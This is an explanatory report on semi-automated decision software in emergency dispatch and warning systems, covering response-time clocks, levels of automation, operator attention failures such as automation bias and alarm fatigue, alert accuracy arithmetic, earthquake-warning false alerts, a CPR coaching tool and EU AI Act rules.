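# Semi-automated decisions in emergency response: time saved and operators' attention

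## Where software enters an emergency response and what operators must attend to

Emergency response is the work of learning that people are in danger, deciding what help they need and getting it to them. Much of it happens in control rooms, which include the centres that answer emergency numbers such as 911, ambulance dispatch rooms, and the desks where analysts watch wildfire cameras or seismic sensors. Software has long stored calls and drawn maps in these rooms. Increasingly, it also transcribes what callers say, flags a probable cardiac arrest, ranks the waiting calls or picks the ambulance. A decision is semi-automated when software prepares it and a person can still confirm, change or stop it. That person is the operator, who may be a call-taker, dispatcher, analyst, forecaster or control-room worker. An alert is a message from the software to the operator that an event may need action.

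Whether the arrangement helps depends on which part of the response it speeds up, and on what the operator is doing in the meantime.

### One call, one warning and their clocks

In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, police chief Ramos describes a process that has changed little since the 1980s, in which a person answers the call, enters the information, determines the priority and sends someone. An ambulance call needs to be divided into smaller steps because each step is timed separately. For example, a woman calls because her husband has collapsed in the kitchen.

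| Step | Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringing | Answer time | the call reaches the centre | a call-taker picks up |
| Answering | Location time | the call-taker picks up | the centre has an address that a crew can find |
| Recognising the problem | Recognition time | the call-taker picks up | the call-taker realises that the heart has stopped |
| Setting priority | Triage time | the call-taker picks up | the call enters the dispatch queue with a priority code |
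| Choosing a vehicle | Assignment time | the call enters the queue | a crew receives the job |
| Travel | Turnout and travel time | the crew receives the job | the crew reaches the address |
| Instructions to the caller | Time to first compression | the call-taker picks up | the caller first presses on the chest |

Services use different names for these intervals, and some start measuring them at different moments, so figures from two centres are often hard to compare. The steps also overlap, so adding the intervals together does not give the total wait. A dispatcher may send an ambulance based on an address and the word "collapsed" while the call-taker is still asking questions, and the call-taker continues giving instructions while the crew is driving.

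A small formula shows why a gain on one of them can disappear. Let D be the moment at which the dispatcher is ready to send an ambulance, and F the moment at which the ambulance becomes free. Then

arrival = max(D, F) + turnout time + travel time

Suppose software brings D forward from 90 seconds to 60. If an ambulance is idle, it reaches the kitchen half a minute sooner, but if the only crew within reach finishes with its last patient at four minutes, the ambulance arrives no sooner. The half minute may still help, because a call-taker who recognises the arrest earlier can get the wife to start chest compressions earlier. A study that measured only the ambulance's arrival time would miss that gain.

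The total wait for an ambulance has been growing in the United States. HealthDay's *When Every Minute Counts, More 911 Callers Are Waiting For Help* (2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis of 173 million calls from 2018 to 2025. In half of all critical calls, the ambulance now takes at least eight minutes to arrive, up from seven in 2018. In about 1 in 39, it takes half an hour or more, up from 1 in 57. In places where ambulance stations closed, a problem that faster triage does not address, the wait grew by about two minutes on average in the following year.

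In the same analysis, about 14% of patients with suspected cardiac arrest in 2025 died at the scene when the ambulance came within five minutes, 52% when it took up to ten and nearly 67% when it took up to twenty. The Post did not tie any single death to a slow ambulance, and the percentages do not isolate the effect of delay, since patients far from a station may differ from patients near one in other ways.

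An area-wide warning may begin without any caller. Say that a camera on a ridge records a smudge above the trees. The detection clock runs from ignition to the first alert. An analyst then studies the image, perhaps turns a second camera towards the spot, and settles whether it shows smoke, dust or low cloud; this is the confirmation clock. An official with the power to order an evacuation weighs the wind, the roads and the hour, and the decision clock runs until that official makes up their mind. Then somebody has to word the message, mark out the area and send it, and the message clock stops only when phones sound in the houses at risk. For the people in those houses the quantity that counts is lead time:

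lead time = arrival of the hazard − arrival of the message

When software flags smoke ten minutes sooner, residents gain those ten minutes if everyone who handles the alert acts at once, but they gain no time if the official in charge waits for an aircraft to fly over the ridge at first light before deciding.

### Degrees of automation

Software can have more or less power at any of these steps, and at the lowest level it only supplies information. *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, describes systems that transcribe speech, pick out urgent keywords and translate in real time. The call-taker makes every decision, although a highlighted keyword slightly directs their attention.

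At the next degree up, the software makes a recommendation. For example, a panel lights up for a probable cardiac arrest, and the dispatcher has to judge how far to trust it. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* describes a milder case in Washington state, where the county's dispatch centre is helping to pilot a tool named Cora. During an emergency call, Cora can log notes and addresses and offer guides and questions that fit the type of emergency, but it doesn't dictate what the dispatcher asks. It therefore falls somewhere between information and recommendation. The boundaries are not sharp, because a suggested question that every dispatcher always asks is effectively protocol. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated Into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an infographic from the US cybersecurity agency, uses the phrase "decision-support tool"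 for both degrees.

The next two degrees take their names from research on aircraft cockpits, and they differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. Under management by consent, the dispatch program proposes the nearest ambulance, and no ambulance moves until the dispatcher presses a key. Intrado (2026), a company that sells 911 technology, holds as a principle that no AI system may send resources or close an incident unless a person explicitly authorizes it. Under management by exception, the same program would send the ambulance after, say, ten seconds unless the dispatcher cancelled.

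A distracted dispatcher thus delays the response under consent, where the software waits for approval, and lets errors through under exception, where it acts unless stopped. This difference disappears if the dispatcher approves every proposal without reading it, because errors then get through under consent too, and the system is in effect fully automated but slower.

Under full automation, the software acts without an operator having to approve or watch. Earthquake warnings sent to phones within seconds of the first tremor work this way because there is hardly time for anyone to review them. Some telephone lines do too. In Snohomish County, a virtual assistant named Ava has handled more than 220,000 non-emergency calls since 2024, KIRO 7 reports. Those callers could previously wait 10 to 15 minutes for dispatchers who also answered 911. In Monterey County, California, software resolved 2,920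 of 9,635 calls (about 30%) without a call-taker, according to NTIA.

Even on a non-emergency line, Ava has to identify emergencies before an operator hears the call, so that it can transfer those callers to a human dispatcher. Callers can ask for a human, which leaves part of the checking to them. Software also sorts some calls to emergency lines. NTIA's *AI-Powered Call Triage* includes the case of Orleans Parish, Louisiana, which began with 911 calls about road accidents.

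### How attention fails

Everything short of full automation relies on an operator who is paying attention, and attention can fail in several ways that are easy to confuse because they can all end with the same untreated patient. It helps to keep to one example. A dispatcher, who in this centre also answers the calls, works a night shift with software that analyses each conversation and lights a panel when it detects a probable cardiac arrest. (Researchers in Copenhagen have put software of this kind through a randomised trial.)

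Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. A dispatcher in her sixth hour may miss the odd, gasping breaths in the background of a call that she would have caught in her first. This can happen even without software, in a room with only telephones.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. As far as the operator knows, the panel has not missed a cardiac arrest in months, so she has stopped asking her own questions about breathing when the panel stays dark. She may be complacent even on a night when nothing goes wrong. If the software almost never erred and an error did little harm, however, checking only occasionally would be enough and would not be complacent.

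Automation bias is relying on software's output instead of seeking evidence and using one's own judgement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides its usual results into errors of omission and commission. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because no alert came: a caller says her husband is "snoring strangely", the software raises no alert, and the dispatcher codes the call as a faint. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice: the software raises an alert, and the dispatcher tells the caller to start chest compressions even though she has said her husband is asking for water. The paper defines automation bias rather broadly, including the user's declining vigilance over the system. A narrower definition is better for emergency work, because a tired dispatcher needs a different remedy from one who trusts the software too much.

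Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many false ones. A dispatcher who has seen twenty alerts this week, seventeen of them false, might finish typing an address before looking at the next one. Complacency, by contrast, develops when the system gives no alert and none was needed, or seemed to be. The same dispatcher can experience both in one shift, reacting slowly to alerts and failing to look for problems when there are none on the panel.

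A recording of one call will rarely show why an operator missed an arrest. If she catches similar cases early in the shift and misses them late, with or without the panel, vigilance decrement is the likely cause. If she catches them when the panel is off but misses them when it is on but shows no alert, the miss looks like an omission error. Her habits over many calls would show whether complacency led to it.

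The opposite fault is disuse, which means ignoring or switching off software that would have improved the decision. The dispatcher decides that the panel is a nuisance, mutes it, and misses a cardiac arrest that it had flagged correctly. Alarm fatigue, a weakened reaction to alarms, often leads to disuse, which is a settled choice. Muting a panel that made her decisions worse would be sensible and would not count as disuse. The fault also occurs outside dispatch, and Kahn and colleagues include a case of harm from bias against automation involving the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system.

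### Measuring the software

Whether an operator trusts an alert too much or too little depends on how good the alert is, which three measures describe. Each call falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP) are arrests the software flags, false negatives (FN) are arrests it misses, false positives (FP) are other calls it flags, and true negatives (TN) are other calls it does not flag.

Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real events that the software flags.

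Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged.

Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that turn out to be real events.

Buyers tend to hear about sensitivity and specificity. The dispatcher lives with the positive predictive value, which depends on how rare the event is. If p is the share of calls that are real arrests, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

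If a centre takes 10,000 calls, 100 of them for cardiac arrests, software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% will flag 90 of the arrests and miss 10. It will also flag 5% of the other 9,900 calls, or 495 false alerts. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are therefore real, a positive predictive value of about 15%. If the same software runs only on calls where someone has already reported an unconscious person, and one in ten of those calls is for an arrest, the positive predictive value rises to about 67%.

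The software leaves 9,415 calls unflagged, including the 10 arrests it misses. A dispatcher who double-checked every unflagged call would find an arrest about once in 940 calls. A tool with two respectable figures can therefore create the conditions for alarm fatigue with flagged calls and complacency with unflagged ones.

### How common the software is

Estimates of how many 911 centres use AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Survey* (Carey, 2026), published on 3 December by the trade site EMS1, reports that 42% of centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, but "evaluating" can mean very little. The figure comes from the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Because the respondents were individuals, their answers give a reliable share of centres only if large centres did not respond many times over. The respondents thought that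 AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers.

Intrado claimed in June 2026 that nearly half of 911 professionals were already using AI. That is a higher figure for what should be a narrower category, and it comes from a vendor. It might still be right if large centres adopt AI first or if staff use tools their centre never bought.

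A 2025 survey is more useful in one respect, because it separates the uses of AI. The vendor Carbyne ran it with NENA, the association of 911 professionals, and Police1 reports 1,379 respondents. According to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, 25% reported using AI for transcription, 19% for translation and 10% in triage pilots. The article's 42% figure refers to respondents who were not yet using AI but were interested in it. Triage, the use closest to a semi-automated decision about who gets help first, had the smallest share of the three.

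AI adoption is much further along on non-emergency lines, at least in some states. In Utah, 24 of 28 centres already use AI for these calls, according to FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley*. A single adoption rate averages over these very different uses.

### Where opinions divide

One view is that software should act first and operators should correct it afterwards, because people die when help is delayed. Another is that a person should make the decision, however good the software's recommendation, because someone has to judge unusual cases and be accountable for the result. A third is that a human check protects people only if the operator is still paying attention, so requiring the operator to press an approval key does little by itself.

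Much of the disagreement is over questions of fact, such as whether the time software saves at the console gets help sooner to a patient or a household in a fire's path, how much less attentive operators become when software makes the first assessment, and what has happened in real control rooms when their attention fell. If the answers are bad, it still matters whether a centre can keep its operators attentive without losing the time it saved.

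## The case for letting software act first

Tyler Jamison, a police lieutenant writing for the trade site Police1, imagines a dispatch centre where software analyses a call and sends officers to a major incident within seconds. Dispatchers would mainly oversee the system and decide unusual cases. The article is a scenario exercise from a California police training programme and appeared in a commercially sponsored series. Jamison does not think the technology is ready, and even the vendor Intrado wants a person to authorize every dispatch.

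The argument for going further has four steps:

1. Delay does measurable harm to people in an emergency.
2. Much of the delay comes from a person listening, judging and approving.
3. Software can do that part faster, and well enough.
4. Therefore the response should start when the software is ready, while a person supervises and can stop it.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because software could be fast and usually right and still do more harm through its false alerts than it prevents through its speed. "Well enough" therefore has to mean that acting early on a false event does less harm than waiting on a real one. Whether it does depends on which actions the software starts.

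### What a minute is worth

Delay should matter most in cardiac arrest. The review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that cell injury starts 60 to 90 seconds after circulation stops. Irreversible brain damage speeds up after about four minutes unless someone starts CPR, the chest compressions that keep some blood moving.

*Police as first reponders improve out-of-hospital cardiac arrest survival* estimates the effect of delay from 520 cases. Each minute before CPR multiplied the odds of survival by about 0.92, so a patient with a 10% chance would have about 9.2% a minute later. Police officers started CPR after 6.6 minutes on average and ambulance crews after 11, but who arrived first made no significant difference once the analysis allowed for that time and for the patient's age and sex. This is good evidence for the first premise. However, nothing in a control room, software included,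 can shorten the time before someone phones for help. Callers took roughly two minutes, and each minute cut the odds of survival by about 12%.

Delay before CPR also seems to affect survival separately from delay before the ambulance arrives. *Do differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest* compares patients who collapsed in front of an ambulance crew with patients who collapsed in front of a bystander. Thirty-day survival was 27.3% in the first group. In the second, it was 17.5% with bystander CPR and 5.0% without. After adjustment for the crew's response time, the odds of survival in the second group were still only 0.56 times those in the first with bystander CPR, and 0.23 times without it. Patients who received bystander CPR may have had better chances anyway, and no adjustment can fully remove that difference.

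Models built on a constant loss per minute need care. *Timing is survival* simulates four Norwegian municipalities with the curve

survival(t) = S₀ × (1 − r)^(t − t₀)

where S₀ is survival at the local mean response time t₀ and r is the share lost with each further minute. For Bergen, with a mean response time of 10.2 minutes, survival rises from 47.7% to 51.2% if the call comes one minute earlier, which is believable. If it comes ten minutes earlier, survival reaches 98.5%, which is not, given that barely a quarter of patients lived when a crew watched them collapse.

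The evidence linking ambulance response times in general to patient survival is surprisingly weak. Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival*, reviewed 115 studies of 691,056 patients and found no reliable link. Pooling the 27 cardiac-arrest studies with comparable figures gave an odds ratio of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.21), where 1 means no association. The results for trauma (1.21, 0.80 to 1.84) and drowning (0.87, 0.68 to 1.13) were no clearer. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

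That failure to find an effect does not prove that minutes don't matter. Almost all the studies were observational, and dispatchers try to send the fastest help to the sickest patients, which can make a fast response look useless or even harmful. The cardiac-arrest studies also disagreed so widely that their average is of little use to a planner. *Longer collapse-to-first-medical-contact interval is independently associated with ROSC in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* cites large registries in Japan, Korea and Sweden in which each extra minute of ambulance response cut the odds of survival with good brain function by 10 to 15%. Yet among its own patients, a longer wait was associated with a better chance of the heart restarting. The paper gives differences in case mix as a possible reason.

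*Does temporary location of ambulances (“fluid deployment”) affect response times* compared ambulances at temporary standby points with other ambulances. The standby ambulances arrived about two minutes sooner and found 1.5% of patients dead on arrival, against 2.3% for the others. This is somewhat stronger evidence of cause and effect because call-takers used the same medical criteria for both groups. However, patients were not randomly assigned, so differences between neighbourhoods could still explain part of the gap.

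The best-designed study comes from policing. Criminologists had long believed that police rarely catch an offender by responding quickly, largely because a 1970s study in Kansas City found no correlation between officers' travel time and arrests. The usual explanation was that victims called too late for speed to matter. Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2018), in *The Effect of Police Response Time on Crime Clearance Rates*, object that the Kansas City study covered only two neighbourhoods for four months, ignored later arrests and did not try to separate cause from correlation.

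Economists used the records of the Greater Manchester Police from 2008 to 2014. Response officers there often set out from their station, and each of the 11 divisions sends its own officers. Two crimes a few hundred metres apart, on opposite sides of a division boundary, can therefore be at very different distances from the officers who respond. The economists compared crimes within cells of 556 by 332 metres, so they could treat distance as nearly random and as affecting little besides response time. A 10% longer response time lowered the share of crimes cleared by 4.7 percentage points. The effect was larger for thefts than for violent crimes, and officers who arrived sooner more often made an arrest at the scene or got a suspect's name from a victim or witness.

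This strongly supports the first premise, but faster responses may help less with the average crime. The estimate is much larger than a simple correlation in the same data, and Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier suggest that distance delays officers most for the crimes where delay matters most.

### How much of the delay software can remove

As a baseline for CPR by telephone, the call-taker recognises the cardiac arrest about 75 seconds into the call, and the first compression comes at about 176 seconds. Recognition therefore accounts for about 43% of the wait. The other 101 seconds are spent getting the phone to the patient, moving him onto a hard surface and persuading a frightened relative to start compressions. *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* analyses 200 recorded ambulance calls, in which the caller was most commonly the patient's spouse.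 In 106 of them, more than one person spoke to the call-taker, so the call-taker may have to give an instruction twice.

Software has made some progress in recognising cardiac arrests from emergency calls. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) summarises a retrospective analysis of 108,607 calls in which software recognised arrests after a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for dispatchers. The software also recognised more of the arrests, 84.1% compared with 72.5%. In another analysis, of 851 cardiac-arrest calls, software was 28 seconds faster on average. Both analyses compared software with dispatchers on past calls. The randomised trial in Copenhagen is a harder test because dispatchers there had to act on the alerts. The review found only three studies on recognising an arrest and activating the response.

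The second premise holds better for chest compressions than for ambulances. A saving of 28 seconds is about a sixth of the 176-second wait for the first compression, but only about 6% of an eight-minute wait for an ambulance, and half of critical calls in the United States wait at least that long.

People can also get faster without handing over the decision. In the randomised simulation *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, a simpler script with short, action-oriented prompts helped untrained students recognise an arrest and start compressions sooner. But a better script doesn't fill vacant posts, and the staff shortage is Jamison's best argument for software. He says more than 30% of dispatcher posts in the United States are vacant, up from 15 to 20% before the pandemic. When no dispatcher is free, calls may go unanswered without software. He also concedes that software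 identifies emotions in speech with only 77% accuracy, a serious weakness if it is to judge callers in distress.

### Earthquake warning, where a human check does not fit

An analyst at a wildfire camera can usually spare a minute to look at the picture. Earthquake warning allows no such pause. ShakeAlert, the system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, works in this order:

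1. The earthquake sends out two kinds of wave. P waves travel faster and are weaker; S waves follow and do more of the damage.
2. The nearest seismometers pick up the P waves and transmit their readings to a processing centre.
3. Software there compares the stations and estimates the location and magnitude.
4. If the estimate is high enough, the software issues a message, which partners pass on to phones. The government's Wireless Emergency Alerts go out at magnitude 5.0 or above, to the area where people should feel at least light shaking.
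5. As more readings come in, the software revises its estimate.

ShakeAlert (2024) records that the first message about the Nevada earthquake of 9 December 2024 went out 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began. The first magnitude estimate, 5.7, matched the later official figure, and the estimated location was off by 5 km.

S waves travel roughly 3.5 km a second, so by the time of that message they had covered about 57 km. Carson City, 63 km from the epicentre, had less than two seconds left, not counting the time needed to deliver the alert to phones. If an operator had taken ten seconds to check the reading, the waves would have covered about 92 km, and the area with no warning would have been 2.6 times as large. That area would have included the places closest to the epicentre, where shaking is usually strongest.

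A year later, at 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, the same process led the software to issue a false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake east of Carson City. ShakeAlert (2025) predicted that shaking would reach the city in about seven seconds and Reno in about twelve. People as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the supposed epicentre, received the alert, and the agency cancelled it several minutes later (Fang, 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*).

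USGS's preliminary analysis, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), describes a failure involving five seismometers, which is more complicated than the early explanation of a faulty power system at one station. Three seismometers produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned. A fourth was faulty, and a fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient. Comparing several stations is meant to catch a single bad sensor, but it protects much less when three of the five share a fault.

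No operator could have identified the false trigger in seven seconds, and the cancellation took minutes. USGS is trying to fix the problem by changing how the software recognises false triggers, while keeping the requirement for extremely rapid alerts. That seems right for this hazard. Waiting for a person would have prevented the false alert, but it would also have withheld useful warnings from people near real earthquakes.

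False and exaggerated alerts still do harm, mostly by reducing trust. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reports that five Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to the agency after the December error to stress how much the public relies on it. In March 2026 the agency's automated detection reported several more earthquakes that had not happened, this time without setting off phones. On 13 April a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck Lyon County, where the software had placed the false December earthquake. ECNS's *5.7 magnitude earthquake hits U.S. state Nevada* (2026) reports that a ShakeAlert notification went out across the region. Anyone who had silenced the alerts after December would have missed that notification.

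In June the software overestimated a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in northern California, and the warning reached Reno, more than 180 miles away. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026), Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered. Rowe is working with the USGS to bring ShakeAlert to Nevada, so she is not a neutral judge of it. But her preference is reasonable when a false alert just frightens most people and sends them under a table for a minute.

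### ChatCPR and the telephone instructions

The coaching that a call-taker gives after recognising a cardiac arrest is a newer candidate for letting software act first. In May 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego and other institutions published a test of ChatCPR, an AI agent that coaches bystanders through CPR. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes the work.

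The team first scored CPR instructions from general-purpose models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in simulated emergencies against a checklist drawn from CPR guidelines. On average, the models covered 90% of the basic steps, such as where to press, and 70% of the more advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The team then built ChatCPR from dispatcher training materials and CPR guidance, and revised it until it stopped making particular mistakes. It scored 100% in the same simulations.

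For the comparison with people they used 12 real 911 calls, all publicly available, in which a dispatcher had given CPR instructions.

| Share of checklist steps covered | Dispatchers | ChatCPR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic steps | 85% | 100% |
| Advanced steps | 63% | 99% |

The large gap on the advanced steps supports the claim that software can do part of the job well, but it is less useful as evidence about speed. The dispatcher in every call had already reached CPR instructions, so the comparison provides little evidence about the 75 seconds before recognition. The checklist measures how complete the instructions were, but longer instructions might delay or confuse a bystander. The developers had also built the tool from the kind of guidance that earns points on the checklist. This was a proof of concept without live patients, so nobody knows yet whether callers would press harder, sooner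 or at a better rate.

The researchers present ChatCPR as a complement to human responders, not a replacement for dispatchers, and ask for real-world trials, safeguards and continued human oversight. One of them, John Ayers, says in MedCity News' *ChatGPT Wants to Improve Your Health — ChatCPR Might Actually Save Your Life* that CPR loses effectiveness with every minute of delay. The team released the tool as open source and is not selling it, although Ayers hopes that companies will build on it. He also thinks it could eventually run on a phone without an internet connection. A caller stuck in a queue, who would otherwise have no help, could then start compressions before a dispatcher picked up.

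### Crews sent to false events

Letting software send an ambulance is harder to justify than letting it send a phone warning or give a spoken instruction, because another patient may need the ambulance. The main objection to letting software act first is that it saves seconds in real emergencies but also sends ambulances to false alarms.

The number of false alerts for each life saved depends heavily on the share of alerts that are real, as a rough calculation shows. The software in the earlier example flagged 90 real arrests and 495 other calls. On the generous assumption that each flagged arrest gets help 28 seconds sooner, and that those seconds matter as much as seconds saved before CPR, a patient's chance of survival would rise from 10% to about 10.4%. That is one more survivor for roughly every 265 flagged arrests. The software would also raise about 1,450 false alerts for each additional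 survivor, or about 130 if it ran only on calls about unconscious people. Many of the patients in these false alerts would need an ambulance anyway, so in both cases there would be fewer wasted journeys than false alerts.

Each unnecessary journey adds danger. Hansen, Rehn and colleagues (2023) warn in *Ambulance and Helicopter Response Times in Emergency Medical Services* that driving fast and breaking traffic rules endangers patients and crews and may harm public safety, with little evidence of benefit outside conditions such as cardiac arrest and trauma. A crew on a false call is also unavailable to others, and the delay for the next patient may be longer than the time saved for the first.

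Police patrols have a similar problem when officers are called away from their own beats. PoliSciData summarises research in which a 10% fall in police presence at a location was associated with a 7% rise in crime there. A dispatch program that sent officers to every possible incident could therefore lose some of the benefit measured in Manchester.

Supporters of acting first can answer that a dispatch is reversible. If software alerts a crew 44 seconds into the call and the dispatcher finds at 75 seconds that the patient is awake and talking, the crew has lost about half a minute and may not have left the station. The early start therefore helps in a real emergency without wasting much time on a false alarm. But the dispatcher must be listening to the call during that half minute and be ready to overrule the software.

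## The case for keeping the decision with a person

Many people in emergency dispatch want no ambulance to leave the station until a dispatcher has decided to send it, which would give dispatchers more control than the power to cancel one. In their view, software may listen, search and suggest, but the decision to send help belongs to someone who has heard the caller.

Emergencies vary widely, which is a reason to keep the decision with a person. An accuracy figure describes how software performs on calls like the ones in its test, and an unusual call may resemble none of them. In LSE's *AI emergency service 911 calls the limitations of AI* (2025), the conversation analyst Elizabeth Stokoe discusses a call in which a woman rings 911 and appears to order a pizza, because she can't safely say what is wrong. Taken literally, her words suggest a prank or a wrong number, but a good dispatcher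 wonders why she stays on the line. Software could learn to recognise that call because it is now famous, but another frightened caller may disguise a request for help in a different way.

The other part of the argument is accountability. If nobody sends help and the woman is hurt, someone has to explain why. Unlike a program, the dispatcher can do that, provided she really made the decision herself.

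### What experienced call handlers notice

Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon (2026), in *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*, interviewed four call handlers at West Midlands Police in England. The handlers had many years' experience, including with 999, the British emergency number, and 101, the police non-emergency line. The interviews followed the Critical Decision Method, in which an expert recounts one memorable case from start to finish and the interviewer asks what the expert was thinking at each decision and how they dealt with uncertainty. The researchers then grouped the handlers' statements by stage of the call, drew a diagram of the work and checked it with the handlers.

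They used the diagram to separate two kinds of mental effort. A "cognitive pain point" is effort that adds little to the quality of the decision, so it is a good candidate for automation. A "cognitive value point" is where the handler's thinking improves the result, so software should support that thinking without replacing it.

One task can involve both a pain point and a value point. Early in a call, the handler chooses a log type, which determines the form to complete and the questions to ask. Remembering all the log types is a pain point. One handler said that half the room would forget the one for unlawful encampments. Choosing the right log type is a value point. If a caller has been beaten up by his own relatives, for example, the handler will probably log domestic abuse rather than assault and ask different questions.

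The handlers said they usually know how urgent an emergency is within the first minute, from very little information. One handler gave a call the highest priority because shouting broke out after the caller had dialled 999. A complete transcript of the caller's words could omit that shouting.

Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon concluded that software for recognising emergencies would bring little benefit in most cases, though it looks like an obvious use of AI. They saw much more value in software for checking the caller's location. When the phone gives only a rough position, the handler searches several systems by hand, which takes time and distracts from comforting the caller.

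| Task | What software should do |
|---|---|
| Recognising obvious emergencies | little, because experienced handlers already do it well |
| Recognising less obvious emergencies | help, using cues that experts know to be meaningful |
| Confirming the location | combine the address data automatically and let the handler review it |
| Choosing a log type | suggest the type and a clear title |
| Searching for related information | learn which searches handlers make and combine the results |
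| Completing the risk assessment | help with consistency, and automate more for lower-risk incidents |

This supports keeping the decision with a person, but less strongly than it first appears. By the researchers' own rule, tasks with little uncertainty suit automation, and an obvious emergency involves little uncertainty. Their reasons for leaving the decision to the handler don't show that software would decide worse. The main reason is that automation would save little time. They add that handlers have to justify their decisions, which could be difficult if the software's reasoning is unclear.

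The sample also consists of only four handlers, all from one police force. The researchers deliberately chose experienced handlers and accept that software may help newer staff more. Handlers can't recount emergencies they never recognised, and in the larger of the two call analyses described earlier, dispatchers missed more cardiac arrests than the software did. A cardiac arrest may sound like snoring, which is harder to recognise as an emergency than the shouting in an assault, so the police handlers' accounts may not apply to an ambulance service.

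### The positions of professional bodies

The main professional bodies favour AI more than this view might suggest. The statements below are all less strict than the vendor Intrado's principle that a person must authorize every dispatch.

*112 Day Recommendations* (2025), from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), which works to improve emergency communications across Europe, holds that AI could considerably improve the work of emergency centres. EENA tried out several tools in 2024 and found that some needed further adjustment. It wants developers to design specifically for these centres, since the software has to cope with poor audio and protect sensitive recordings. It also warns that poor software could put callers' lives at risk and that unrepresentative data could lead to discrimination. A user could also hide deliberate racial profiling by claiming that the AI had made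 the analysis. EENA formally recommends full compliance with the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight, but doesn't propose a stricter rule.

*Operational challenges of large-scale emergency call systems* (2026), a guest article on EENA's website, argues that software should give call-takers cues about risk or distress and leave the decisions to them. Fahri Gürcan, who wrote it and is a technical specialist in Turkey's national 112 system, thinks purely human classification has its own problems, because panic, background noise and language barriers already cause delays and wrong routing.

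April Heinze of the National Emergency Number Association (NENA) in the United States says in Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* that someone reporting an emergency should hear a reassuring, competent and empathetic human voice. Her position concerns who speaks to the caller, so a centre could follow it and still let software choose which ambulance to send.

The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (IAED) writes the question protocols that many dispatchers follow. *Realizing AI's Potential While Respecting Intellectual Property Rights* (2025), a joint statement by the IAED and Priority Dispatch, the company that distributes the protocols, says the two organisations are exploring how to integrate AI "safely and responsibly". Most of the statement, however, forbids AI companies to use the protocols without a licence, so it is more about ownership than about who should decide.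 Even when a person decides, their judgement is not entirely free, because software called ProQA already automates the protocols' logic, and dispatchers who follow it give up some discretion in return for consistency.

ACEP's *Statement of Principles* (2026), which several emergency medicine organisations signed in July, says that emergency physicians should retain authority over decisions about patient care. Police chief Ramos takes a looser position on dispatch. He wants human judgement at the centre of critical decisions, but he also expects dispatchers to become supervisors who step in when a case is complex or high-risk. He describes panels of police professionals and community members who worried about misinterpreted information and system failures, though many participants thought that careful use of AI would do more good than harm.

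### What European law requires

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(d) covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters, medical aid and other first responders or prioritise their dispatch, and to triage emergency patients. The Act permits these uses but imposes duties, which EENA summarises as risk management, quality management, human oversight, and standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some uses also need an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights before they begin.

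The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of where the boundary lies. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, before formal adoption.

| What the software does | Status under point 5(d) in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sets the urgency of 112 calls and routes responders | high-risk |
| Listens to a live call and helps the call-taker judge its severity | high-risk |
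| Flags life-threatening calls in a queue, while a call-taker decides what to do | high-risk |
| Sends wildfire crews or clearly recommends where to send them | high-risk |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | outside |
| Models how a wildfire might spread | outside |

The software that lights a panel for a probable cardiac arrest would therefore be high-risk, even though it only advises. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that putting a person in charge doesn't change the classification, because the system's intended purpose stays the same. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with a high-risk classification.

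The treatment of keywords is less convincing. Software that picks out "not breathing" falls under point 5(d) if it uses those words to rate the urgency, but not if it leaves the assessment to the call-taker, even though highlighting them still influences where she looks. Forecasting tools are covered only if their purpose is to decide when or where to send emergency services. On that reading, an earthquake warning that goes straight to phones would fall outside point 5(d), which fits the practical case for leaving people out of the decision to send it.

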